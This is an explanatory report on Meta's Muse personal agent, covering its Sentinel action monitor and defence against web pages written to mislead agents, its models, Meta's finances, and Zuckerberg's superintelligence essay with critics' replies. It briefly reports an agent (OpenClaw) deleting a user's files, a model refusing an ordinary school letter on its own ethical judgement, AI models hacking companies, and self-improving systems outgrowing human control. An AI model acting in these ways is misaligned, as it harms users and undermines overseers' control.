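# Muse in Meta's plan for personal superintelligence, and how Meta means to earn money from it

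## What Muse is and how Meta earns its money

Muse is a personal AI agent that Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person across that person's accounts. For example, it can send an email and deal with the reply, as well as draft the email as a chatbot can. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI organisation that Alexandr Wang leads, built Muse. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) presented the agent as a first step towards "personal superintelligence", a phrase that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, uses for very capable AI that each person directs towards their own goals.

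Meta earned about 98% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from advertisements in its apps, but Muse shows no advertisements. Muse is also expensive to run and free for most people, which makes it an odd product to offer while Meta is spending more on computing than ever before.

### The agent and the models that share its name

Meta uses the name Muse for both a family of AI models and the agent. A model is a trained system that takes in words or images and produces an output. The agent is a product built around a model. It adds a web browser, a memory of the user, stored logins, and rules about which actions need permission.

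Muse on its own is the name of the agent. Meta unveiled Muse Spark, the model behind the agent at launch, in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It released an update, Muse Spark 1.3, six days before the agent, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) quotes Wang as expecting the update's improvements to help with personal agents. Muse Wonder followed in mid-October. Zuckerberg calls it Meta's first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable anywhere. Android Authority also lists Muse Glimmer among the year's earlier releases, and Muse Image produces variations of advertisers' pictures.

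### One task, from request to finish

Meta names lowering a bill as one use of Muse. Suppose a customer wants to pay less after their broadband provider raises its price. By Meta's account of how Muse works, the job would go roughly like this.

The customer messages Muse as they would a friend, in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp, and asks it to lower the bill. Muse makes a plan, which might be to look up the current contract, find out what the provider and its rivals charge new customers, and then ask the provider for a better price. With an ordinary computer program, somebody would have had to write out those steps in advance. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a language model removes that need because it lets the agent look for the knowledge it lacks as it goes along. Such an agent works in a loop, in which the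 model reads the screen, chooses an action such as following a link or filling in a box, reads the resulting page, and chooses again.

Muse does this in Meta's cloud, on a virtual machine called Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine is software that runs on a larger physical server and behaves like a separate computer. Each user gets one, which holds the agent, the user's data and the logins for any services the user has connected. Other users' agents cannot reach it. The user can see the browser Muse is working in, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Because the machine runs in a data centre and not on the user's phone, Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. This matters when Muse is dealing with a bill, because a provider may take days to answer.

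Muse needs access to the customer's account to look up the contract. The customer chooses which services to connect and how much access to give, so Muse might be able to read email but not send it. Passwords go into a secure store, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

Everything Muse tries to send to the internet then has to pass Sentinel, an agent that runs on the same machine but separately from Muse. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that Sentinel also distinguishes read access from write access. Submitting a cancellation form, for example, changes something for the customer, while opening a price list does not. Users can also limit a permission to one task, one service, one transaction or a set period.

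The separation is meant to guard against web pages containing text written to mislead an agent into acting against its user. If a single system both read the page and decided what to send out, fooling it once would be enough. With Sentinel in between, a hostile page has to get past two systems, though the design doesn't guarantee that none will.

Suppose Muse has found a cheaper plan and drafted a message to the provider. It checks with the customer before it sends an email or buys anything. If the new plan requires a payment, Muse can make it through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* that Link issues a single-use card number for each purchase, so Muse never has the customer's real card details. Afterwards, the customer can review a log of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

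Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which defeats the purpose of asking. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones go ahead once the user has authorised them. Asking too rarely is also risky. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave a different agent, OpenClaw, access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. An approval step would help in a case like hers, but it does much less for a customer who approves a mediocre broadband deal because Muse missed a better one.

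A company can also refuse to deal with Muse. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, and a broadband provider could do the same. Muse's ability to finish these jobs therefore depends partly on companies that may have no reason to cooperate.

At launch, Muse was available only to people aged 18 and over in the United States, on iPhones, Android phones and the web. Meta planned to add it to its AI glasses later. Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that Muse also had users in Canada by 21 October. According to Wang, most people can do what they need on the free version. Heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month.

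Those paid plans exist partly because every pass through the loop costs Meta money for inference, which means running a trained model to serve users. A chatbot can often answer a question with one run of its model. The broadband job would take many runs, and Meta also has to provide the customer's virtual machine. Wang told Axios that subscriptions help cover the computing costs.

### Where the money comes from today

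Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, 26% more than a year earlier (Meta, 2026). Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). PPC Land's breakdown for the same quarter of 2025 shows that advertising made up almost the same share of revenue.

| Source of revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
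|---|---|---|
| Advertising in the apps | $50.08 billion | $63.06 billion |
| Other revenue from the apps | $0.69 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| Reality Labs (headsets and glasses) | $0.47 billion | about $0.4 billion |
| Total | $51.24 billion | $64.60 billion |

People use Meta's apps for free, and advertisers pay Meta to reach them. Meta's advertising revenue is the number of ads it shows multiplied by their average price. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported 14% more ads than a year earlier at an average price 12% higher. Together, those increases raise advertising revenue by about 28%, the same rate at which Meta's total revenue grew that quarter. The number of ads and the average price both rose again in the third quarter, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026).

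AI already contributes to Meta's advertising business. On its earnings call for the second quarter, Meta (2026) told analysts that its systems now use more of a person's activity to judge which ads are relevant, and that this had significantly raised conversions, the cases in which someone who sees an ad then does what the advertiser wants. Nine million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for making ads. Some of Meta's spending on AI therefore earns money by making advertisements work better, which doesn't require an agent. When Zuckerberg said in October that "our investments are paying off", Meta had just had a quarter of strong advertising growth. Muse had been out for only three weeks when that quarter ended, so the revenue figures can't be used to predict how it will do.

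The $1.1 billion of other app revenue is the closest thing Meta's apps have to a business without advertising. Most of it comes from companies that pay to message customers on WhatsApp and from subscriptions such as Meta Verified, which sells users a verified account. It has grown by more than half in a year but still makes up less than 2% of the total.

Average revenue per user (ARPU) is the revenue for a period divided by the number of users. On an average day in September, 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps, so Meta earned about $17.75 per user for the quarter, or just under $6 a month. A year earlier, the quarterly figure was about $14.50. The number of daily users rose by only 3% in that time, so nearly all of Meta's growth came from earning more per person. Other app revenue was 30 cents per user for the quarter. The worldwide average hides large differences between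 countries, because advertisers pay far more to reach people in rich countries, where Muse has started.

### Spending, cash and the return on Muse

Capital spending is money that a company puts into assets that last for years, which for Meta are mainly servers, data centres and networks. Meta's figure also includes principal payments on finance leases, which are in effect instalments on equipment or buildings. Its capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the figure for a year earlier at $19.4 billion. Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026 as a whole.

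When Meta buys a server, accountants spread the cost over its years of use, so the purchase reduces profit gradually. It reduces free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, much sooner. In the third quarter, Meta's operations generated roughly $32.8 billion in cash, but capital spending was slightly higher, leaving free cash flow at minus $2.1 billion. In the same quarter of 2025, free cash flow was plus $10.6 billion.

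Meta is still very profitable. Its operating profit, the revenue left after the costs of running the business, fell from $20.5 billion to $13 billion because of a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, profit would have risen to $22.9 billion, Xinhua reports. It would still have fallen as a share of revenue, from 40% to about 35%.

Muse has to earn enough to cover the cost of its own inference and justify the servers it occupies. It does not have to pay back all of Meta's capital spending, because even without Muse, Meta would need computing capacity to choose advertisements and train models. Meta normally earns its money from advertising, but it has ruled that out for Muse, which carries no ads and, Meta promises, passes no conversations to the company's ad systems.

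That leaves subscriptions, possible commissions from merchants on what Muse buys, and sales of AI services to businesses. Wang has said only that the company is exploring commerce. At the third quarter's pace, the apps' non-advertising revenue would total only about $4.4 billion a year, or some 3% of Meta's expected capital spending in 2026. Can a personal agent earn a return on spending of that size, and from what sources other than advertising?

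## How Alexandr Wang's laboratory came to build Muse

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which built Muse, exists because Meta's earlier Llama models fell behind. Meta let anyone download and run those models. In January 2025, Zuckerberg said the goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive with closed ones, and the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Llama 4 came out in April to a lukewarm reception (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*).

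Zuckerberg partly blamed the tests. Willison (2025) also quotes him as saying that his team found it fairly easy to tune a version of one Llama 4 model to top a popular leaderboard, but that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower. In *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a deeper problem. A laboratory normally has some people improving its current model while others explore methods for later ones. Meta had put all its exploratory work into Llama 3, so it had no new methods ready for Llama 4. If he is right, more computers would not have solved this problem. Meta's rivals had meanwhile moved on to reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and to mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of input.

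### A call, a memo and a new laboratory

That April, Zuckerberg began asking people for advice, including Alexandr Wang, who at 19 had co-founded Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. They spoke for about 44 minutes, by Zuckerberg's recollection, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Its first principle was "talent density", meaning that a laboratory needs very good people but not many of them. Wang also called for a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with where Llama was heading and was ready to rebuild the team.

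He also wanted Wang to lead it. Within five or six weeks of their first call, the two had agreed that Meta would take 49% of Scale and Wang would move to Meta. Cliprise's *Meta Launches Muse Spark* (2026) puts the price at $14.3 billion, which would value Scale at about $29 billion. Meta was paying largely for someone who could persuade leading researchers to leave other laboratories. Wang was 28 and had run a start-up, not a research group. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) reports that he has faced criticism over his experience ever since.

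MSL has very few layers of management. Wang told the podcaster David Senra that more than 200 people report directly to him, according to 凤凰网's *汪滔交底* (2026). The researchers work in small groups called pods, each with a technical lead who makes the main research decisions. Wang compares frontier research to digging for diamonds, because a researcher may try 100 ideas and find only one that works, but that one can make up for the rest. He thinks researchers need time and computing power more than supervision.

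### OpenClaw and the first prototype

By the summer of 2025, MSL had the goal of building the personal superintelligence that Zuckerberg had described in an essay, but it had no product. The idea for one came from OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue let into her email. Peter Steinberger, then an independent developer, had made it open source, so anyone could read and change its code. OpenClaw ran on the user's own computer and took instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It carried them out using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT Codex 5.3, according to d3dev's *OpenClaw* (2026).

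Nat Friedman, MSL's head of product, was among the first people at the lab to try OpenClaw, early in 2026. He told his agent that he wanted to drink more water, and it used a camera in his home to check whether he did. Wang gave his own agent access to his emails and photographs and asked it to analyse his psychology, which he likened to three years of therapy in one conversation. Mona Sarantakos, who became Muse's product lead, spent a weekend setting up OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. By Monday morning, it had turned her children's school notices into a briefing for the week, she recalls in 凤凰网's *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026).

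Few parents would spend a weekend configuring a computer to get that briefing. Sarantakos concluded that a consumer version would have to be much safer, much simpler to set up, and able to serve far more people. Wang thought OpenClaw's popularity faded because it occasionally amazed people but usually failed them.

In February 2026, Wang and Friedman each wrote to Meta's board. Wang argued that an agent of this kind might be the end point of consumer products. Friedman wrote two papers, "The Claw's the Law" and "Trust Is a Must". The team built a prototype in one to two weeks and showed it to the board. The prototype already had JollyBot, the cartoon creature that represents the agent on screen, and came with an early version of Muse Charm, a small device for carrying the agent around.

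Much of the industry thought at the time that coding agents were the only AI products worth competing over, and Anthropic was well ahead in them. Wang says Meta held back from that market because it is best at consumer products. Bosworth pointed out in July that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to businesses because the money is there and they need it. Meta has advertising profits, so it could afford to choose the consumer market, where revenue was less certain.

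After users noticed that Muse and OpenClaw had identical system files, Friedman said that Meta had written Muse from scratch but that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" it, according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026). One of the shared files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, values and limits in plain text. Meta kept its name and contents because, in Friedman's view, Steinberger, who now works at OpenAI, had got them right. If Meta could reproduce an agent's design within two weeks, its competitors can too, so any lasting advantage for Muse has to come from something other than its design.

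### Seven months of making it reliable

Turning the prototype into a product took about seven months. Agents are hard to make reliable because errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 20-step job only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. A small improvement in the model can therefore determine whether people trust the agent or give up on it.

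Wang's team made a table of more than a hundred specific behaviours and abilities that a good personal agent needs. In 虎嗅网's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Senra interview, he explains how they used it. Each item had its own test, a minimum score for launch and a higher score that counted as good. The team trained the model on the items, reviewed the results for the weakest ones and trained again. Many checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) passed about 80 items and failed about 20. A specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3 was the first to pass them all.

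The team also gave different users different versions of the model and compared the results. Wang says people's experience of Muse was extremely sensitive to the model's quality, including whether it finished tasks consistently, explained itself clearly and asked for guidance when it needed it.

Sarantakos says that only a handful of people used Muse at first, so the team worried less about reliability than about what the product should be. Zuckerberg thought they were too absorbed in getting Muse to carry out tasks and told them to start from the user's goals. This led the engineers to look for ways Muse could help without being asked. When they turned to reliability and security, they found that the industry's published tests didn't cover an agent that acts for its user, so they wrote their own. They also red-teamed Muse, attacking it to find its weaknesses.

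Conversations with Meta AI, the company's older chatbot, mostly consisted of one question and one answer. People exchange many messages with Muse over one task, so there is far more to examine. The team used groups of agents to examine large numbers of real conversations and to generate artificial ones. Over the summer, Meta's employees and some outside testers used Muse in their own lives. Sarantakos had expected them to want help mainly with productivity, health and personal finance, and was surprised by how much they used it for shopping.

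Wang puts the team for the model and the product combined at under 200 people. He kept it small because he thinks products suffer when every manager adds a feature. Sarantakos says there were no formal project reviews; people put a prototype on somebody's phone and let them try it. The headcount excludes the data centres and everyone who runs them, so it does not mean that Muse is cheap.

Accounts of the launch decision differ. Vu Tran, a member of the team, wrote in September that he had wanted to release Muse sooner but Zuckerberg had insisted on fixing privacy and security first. According to 凤凰网, the product was largely finished in May. In August, Instinct, an AI start-up with 14 employees, suddenly became popular. The New York Times reported on 9 October, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Zuckerberg feared losing the lead, called in Wang and Friedman, and decided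 that Muse could be released although risks remained. Meta denies that competition brought the launch forward and points to the months it spent on safety. Wang's table doesn't show which account is right, because he describes it as measuring how well the model did its job, and a model can pass every item while the product still has security risks.

### Muse Spark and Muse Wonder

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, five months before the agent. Meta's finance chief had told Wang that the model had to work. Spark is a reasoning model that handles text and images and can use outside tools, and Meta first used it in Meta AI. It made Meta competitive again, but not the leader. According to *Life After Llama*, Spark scored 47 on a combined measure of coding ability, against 57 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 56 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In Meta's own tests, it came first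 on a set of hard health questions and, narrowly, on a test of web research, both of which people bring to a personal assistant.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and also offered it to outside developers. In August, it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that anyone can download, though it does not offer its strongest models for download. Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth Spark release in five months, followed on 2 September. At its highest setting, which Meta had opened only to partners, it came third on the Intelligence Index, a combined score that the firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests. Only two Claude models scored higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

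Muse Wonder followed in two versions on 12 October. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder in their own software. The stronger Muse Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's coding product. Both accept text, images, audio and video, and answer in text.

The launch post, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), describes two abilities directly relevant to agents. With Active Memory, the model retains facts about a user between conversations and applies them when they matter. In the broadband bill example, it might use the fact that the customer works from home to reject a cheap plan that is too slow. With Active Focus, the model continues a hard task by trying other approaches when one fails, and checks with the user before an important step. Meta planned to offer Wonder to Muse's paying subscribers first, and to use it to develop specialised models for everyone else.

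Meta also tested Wonder Full on tasks it had not been trained for. It did better on them than Spark 1.3's results would predict for a model with the same score on familiar tasks. This is useful in an agent, which often has to use unfamiliar websites. However, Meta chose both sets of tasks.

Against rivals, the results were mixed. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, gives these scores for Wonder Full at release:

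| Test | What the model has to do | Muse Wonder Full | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Produce legal documents that meet every requirement | 13.1% | 8.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| SWE-Marathon | Work on long software projects | 57.5% | 46.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a complete program from scratch | 59% | 70.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Intelligence Index | Combined score on many tests | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

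Wonder Full had the top score on the legal test but failed about seven in eight of the tasks. Meta cautions that the SWE-Marathon scores do not come from a controlled comparison, and that it may not have set up competitors' models as well as possible in its own runs. The Intelligence Index is better evidence because Artificial Analysis runs the tests. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Wonder Full tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the index and beat GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. Meta had good reason, on that measure, to call Wonder Full a frontier model.

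Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, with more tests that have private questions or answers, which makes them harder for developers to train towards. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 9 November, lists Muse Wonder at 44. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, has 46. The drop from 56 to 44 overstates Meta's decline, because the higher figure belongs to Wonder Full and comes from the old index. Even so, at the start of December 2026 the model Meta sells to developers was 14 points behind the October leader.

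### Why Meta trains its own models

Meta could have built Muse on another company's model. On the Cheeky Pint (2026) podcast episode *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg said Meta makes its own models because it trains them "end-to-end to be good personal agents".

One part of the episode, titled "Why the model is the product", presents the idea that much of what users like or dislike about Muse is the model's behaviour, such as whether it remembers a detail at the right moment, tries another approach or asks when it should. A company that rents a model can write instructions for it and build software around it, but the supplier decides what to train the next version to do. Meta trains its own models, so it can find a weak item in its table and train the next one to do better on it.

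Zuckerberg's favourite example of Muse's use of vision is the coaching it gives him in mixed martial arts. He practises in front of cameras, and between rounds Muse writes code to pull stills from the video and judges his balance and hip position. It has to answer within a one-minute break. Zuckerberg says Meta trained its models on a lot of visual material for uses like this, and that its own store of images and video helps. But he also says he used OpenClaw for the same coaching before Muse was working.

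The best argument against this strategy is that Meta could have rented the best model available and put its effort into the product. OpenClaw, which convinced Meta's executives that personal agents were worth building, ran on models that anyone could rent. Apple has built its new Siri on a version of Google's Gemini, for what Kantrowitz put at about $1 billion. Meta itself rents models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for some of its work. Bosworth even told Kantrowitz that the model "isn't the value", and that consumers would soon stop caring which one they were using.

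Bosworth's reply is mostly about bargaining power. A company with a competitive model of its own can still rent others when they are better or cheaper, but it can stop using a supplier that raises its price. He calls this a "backstop" on how much anyone can charge. This matters more for Muse than for most products, because most people use it for free and each task takes many runs of the model. A supplier that knew Meta had no alternative could take much of what Muse earns. For this to work, Meta's model has to be good enough to switch to, even if it isn't the best.

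There is less evidence for the claim that Meta's own training makes a better agent. The comparisons Wang describes were between versions of Meta's models, so they show that Muse needs a good model, but not that Meta has to make it. And Claude Opus 5.5 beat Muse Wonder Full on OSWorld V2.1, which tests how well a model operates a computer, a task close to what Muse does in its browser.

Meta's case looks better for cheap models. Muse Ember, which Meta released in November, scores 36 on the new index, the same as Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, but costs about a third as much per task ($0.14 against $0.41). Ember also matches Muse Wonder, which costs $6.95 per task, on AutomationBench-AA, one of the index's tests of knowledge work. These costs are based on the prices developers pay, which may differ from what Meta spends to run its models. But if much of what people ask of Muse is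 no harder than the tasks in that test, Meta may gain more from owning a cheap model than a frontier one.

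## Meta's case: a personal agent for billions of people

Cheap models matter to Meta because Zuckerberg wants billions of people to have a personal agent and expects most of them to use it for free. He first set out the idea in a short memo in July 2025 and expanded it into a long essay in August 2026. After Muse came out, he applied the idea to Muse in a speech at Meta's Connect conference in September and on the earnings call of 21 October.

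Meta's case combines four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others. The first is that AI should serve each person's own goals and not belong to a few institutions. The second is that spreading AI widely also makes the world safer. The third is that Meta has the reach and the cash to spread it. The fourth is that agents will become more useful as more people and businesses have them.

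### What changed between the memo and the essay

In Meta's memo *Personal Superintelligence*, which is about 600 words long, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that what people would use it for was an open question. He said others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and have humanity live on "a dole of its output", whereas Meta would give the technology to individuals. He did not mention agents. The only products he described were devices such as glasses, which would see and hear what the wearer sees and hears and become people's main computers.

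The essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, is about ten times as long, and it lists a personal agent first among the things Meta is building. This agent would work day and night on its owner's health, finances, relationships and hobbies, and people could reach it through glasses, among other ways. Zuckerberg published the essay on 10 August, four weeks before Muse came out. He had already summarised its principles in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) describes. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* quotes him as telling analysts in July that it was "extremely unlikely" that billions of people would not have such an agent in five years.

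Zuckerberg's view of safety changed most. In 2025, he treated safety as a reason for restraint, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) led with that caution in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. By 2026, Zuckerberg regarded wide distribution as the safety measure. He promised to resume releasing open models, and Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day. He presented this as continuous with Meta's long support for open source and did not mention his earlier caution.

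In the essay, he also began to discuss price, promising free versions for billions of people and, for anyone who wants more computing power, an auction that would keep the price as low as possible. Muse came out a month later with fixed monthly prices instead.

At Connect, Zuckerberg said that "the centerpiece of our vision for what we're building is Muse," according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026). He expected Muse to become the personal superintelligence that billions of people use. He also acknowledged that he had once thought virtual reality would reach the mass market before AI.

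### Whose goals AI should serve

Zuckerberg argues that people want different lives and that no expert or machine can work out which life is best, so each person should direct the AI that works for them. He adds that big advances often come from outsiders, such as the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop and believed people could fly.

From this he derives an unusual view of alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He argues that most laboratories use alignment to enforce centrally chosen values. He cites a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school because it judged standardised testing unethical. Meta would align each agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. Muse's users can already change its voice, appearance and basic personality. According to *扎克伯格谈Muse：AI Agent爆发* (2026), from the Chinese financial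 news site 华尔街见闻, Zuckerberg said in September that he had never believed in a single right personality.

He makes a similar argument about jobs. Computing power will always be limited, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If people can use it to invent very valuable things, doing so will make more sense than automating existing work. But a company that can save a salary may pay more for computing than a person with an idea would. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, also points out that invention and automation go together for businesses.

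People can use a product for years even though it doesn't serve their interests, especially if the harm is gradual or they can't see what a better product would have done for them. So Zuckerberg is wrong to conclude that Meta will have solved alignment with individuals' interests if billions of people are using and scrutinising its agents. He reasons that people will not adopt agents they distrust, but billions of people use Meta's existing apps, and in August the company settled with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health.

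### Safety through a balance of power

Zuckerberg uses the example of a lawyer to explain why he thinks superintelligence is safer when many people have it. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better help. He thinks cybersecurity works the same way, because defenders with powerful AI can repair their systems before attackers get in. In a September interview with the journalist Alex Heath, he gave the example of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It turned to open models after a break-in because it couldn't get access to some closed ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格谈Muse：个人Agent必须从预训练开始设计* (2026).

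On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself. Restricting access for safety reasons would therefore make the world less safe. This is a serious argument against Meta's rivals, some of which had called for a coordinated slowdown. *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg distanced Meta from those calls.

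The argument works best where defence can keep up with attack. A court has a judge and two sides, and a programmer can repair a software flaw once somebody finds it. But giving everyone the ability to design a pathogen would not make anyone immune. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a disaster like an engineered pandemic, which gives no chance to learn from mistakes. Zuckerberg does propose controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He also says that Meta and others should adjust their strategy if harmful examples emerge, but that would do little good if the first example were a pandemic.

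His argument about AI systems that improve themselves also has a problem. He accepts that laboratories which don't allow self-improvement will fall behind, and that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. His safeguard is for people to direct the large majority of computing capacity towards their own goals. But if a self-improving system had 10% of the computers and became 100 times as efficient while the others stayed the same, it would have about 92% of the world's effective capacity. The safeguard therefore works only if people also get the efficiency gains.

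Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that critics derided the essay as fantastical. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far more capable, and called for governments to pause advanced AI development. Newton reported that Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 AI company employees who had signed a statement in July asking the US government for a way to slow development.

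Others doubted the essay's realism or its motives. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* objected that Zuckerberg had not considered that some people may not want an agent or may use one badly. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Newton observed that the essay's policy proposals, including faster approval of data centres and legal protection for training on other models' outputs, match Meta's commercial interests. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and no mention of advertising.

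Zuckerberg has kept his position. "We are optimists because we believe in people," he said at Connect, and he told Heath that he was more worried about a few laboratories or individuals controlling such powerful technology. This responds to people who would restrict access, but the number of people who have these systems doesn't settle Aguirre's question of whether anybody can control them.

### Who controls a Muse agent

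Even if wide distribution is safer, Muse may not distribute power, because Meta runs every Muse agent. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* supports the essay's aim but objects that "access is not power". It argues that an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms does not amount to personal control over AI. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important. But he told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems that Meta designed.

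A Muse user gains some bargaining power against companies. A broadband provider, for example, has a sales department and most of its customers have little time, so an agent that will compare prices and negotiate for days reduces the provider's advantage. The user sets the agent's goals and permissions, but Meta decides how to train the model, what it should refuse to do, which version free users get and how much the paid plans cost, and it can change any of these for everyone at once.

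This is awkward for Zuckerberg because he wants many different agents to check one another, preferably using models from several laboratories whose values differ. A billion Muse agents running the same model would share its blind spots, even if their instructions differed. A security flaw in the model, or a tendency to favour certain merchants, would affect all of them. By his reasoning, the world would be safer with several popular agents than with Muse serving nearly everyone.

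Some users would also have better agents than others. Meta planned to give Muse Wonder to paying subscribers first, and an auction for computing power would favour people with more money. In the courtroom example, both sides would have a superintelligent lawyer, but the richer side could have a better one.

In the essay, Zuckerberg promised a private mode in which even Meta could not read a user's information. On the October call, he said a confidential version of Muse's virtual machine would arrive soon, according to the Chinese translation in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). These safeguards would limit what Meta can see, but Meta would still decide how the agent behaves.

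Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for new models and review each release against them. But he describes Meta as "founder-controlled", and he has the power to replace those directors. In October the company announced a class of non-voting shares, which will let it raise money while protecting his control.

Open models give people more independence. Someone who downloads Muse Glimmer can run an agent on their own computer, and Meta can't change it or take it away. OpenClaw's users can also switch between companies' models. But Zuckerberg told Heath that a profit-making company can keep some of its advanced technology to itself, and few people will set up an agent of their own. Muse is easy to use largely because Meta runs it, which is also why its users have less control.

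Critics have questioned Meta's record of sharing power elsewhere. In the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that tax revenue from Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, had paid for $50,000 bonuses for teachers. Newton cites New York Times reporting that the project involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, and that there was no public meeting before officials unveiled it. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* also finds that Zuckerberg's words and actions don't match. When Heath asked about opposition to data centres, Zuckerberg replied that Meta invests in communities for decades, unlike companies that buy land only to resell it.

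### Why Meta thinks it is the right company

Meta's apps already reach billions of people each day, and many of them can easily try Muse by messaging it on WhatsApp. Meta can also use its advertising profits to fund a free product for years. On the October call, Zuckerberg said this cash would let Meta expand Muse first, and he considered Meta the best company to carry out the strategy.

Meta has both advantages, but so does Google, which has billions of users and an advertising business that pays for free products. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored higher than Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's new index. Meta's cash is limited too. At the end of September, it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities, slightly less than its $83.7 billion of debt.

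Meta's reach is of little use for now, because Muse takes so much computing power that Meta has not yet offered it worldwide. The company is building capacity for more than a billion users over the next few years. In October, Muse was available in two countries, which fits the title of a Southeast Asian reply to the essay, the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*.

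### When agents deal with one another

Zuckerberg told analysts that serving billions of people was both a mission and a strategy. The strategy depends on a network effect, meaning that each person's agent would become more useful as more people and businesses used agents. Muse now often has to work through websites and forms that companies built for human customers. If the broadband provider had an agent too, the two agents could exchange offers directly. Two friends' agents could compare calendars and arrange a dinner.

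If this worked, it could give Muse a lasting advantage that its design does not provide. A competitor might copy the product in weeks but would take much longer to persuade millions of people and businesses to switch.

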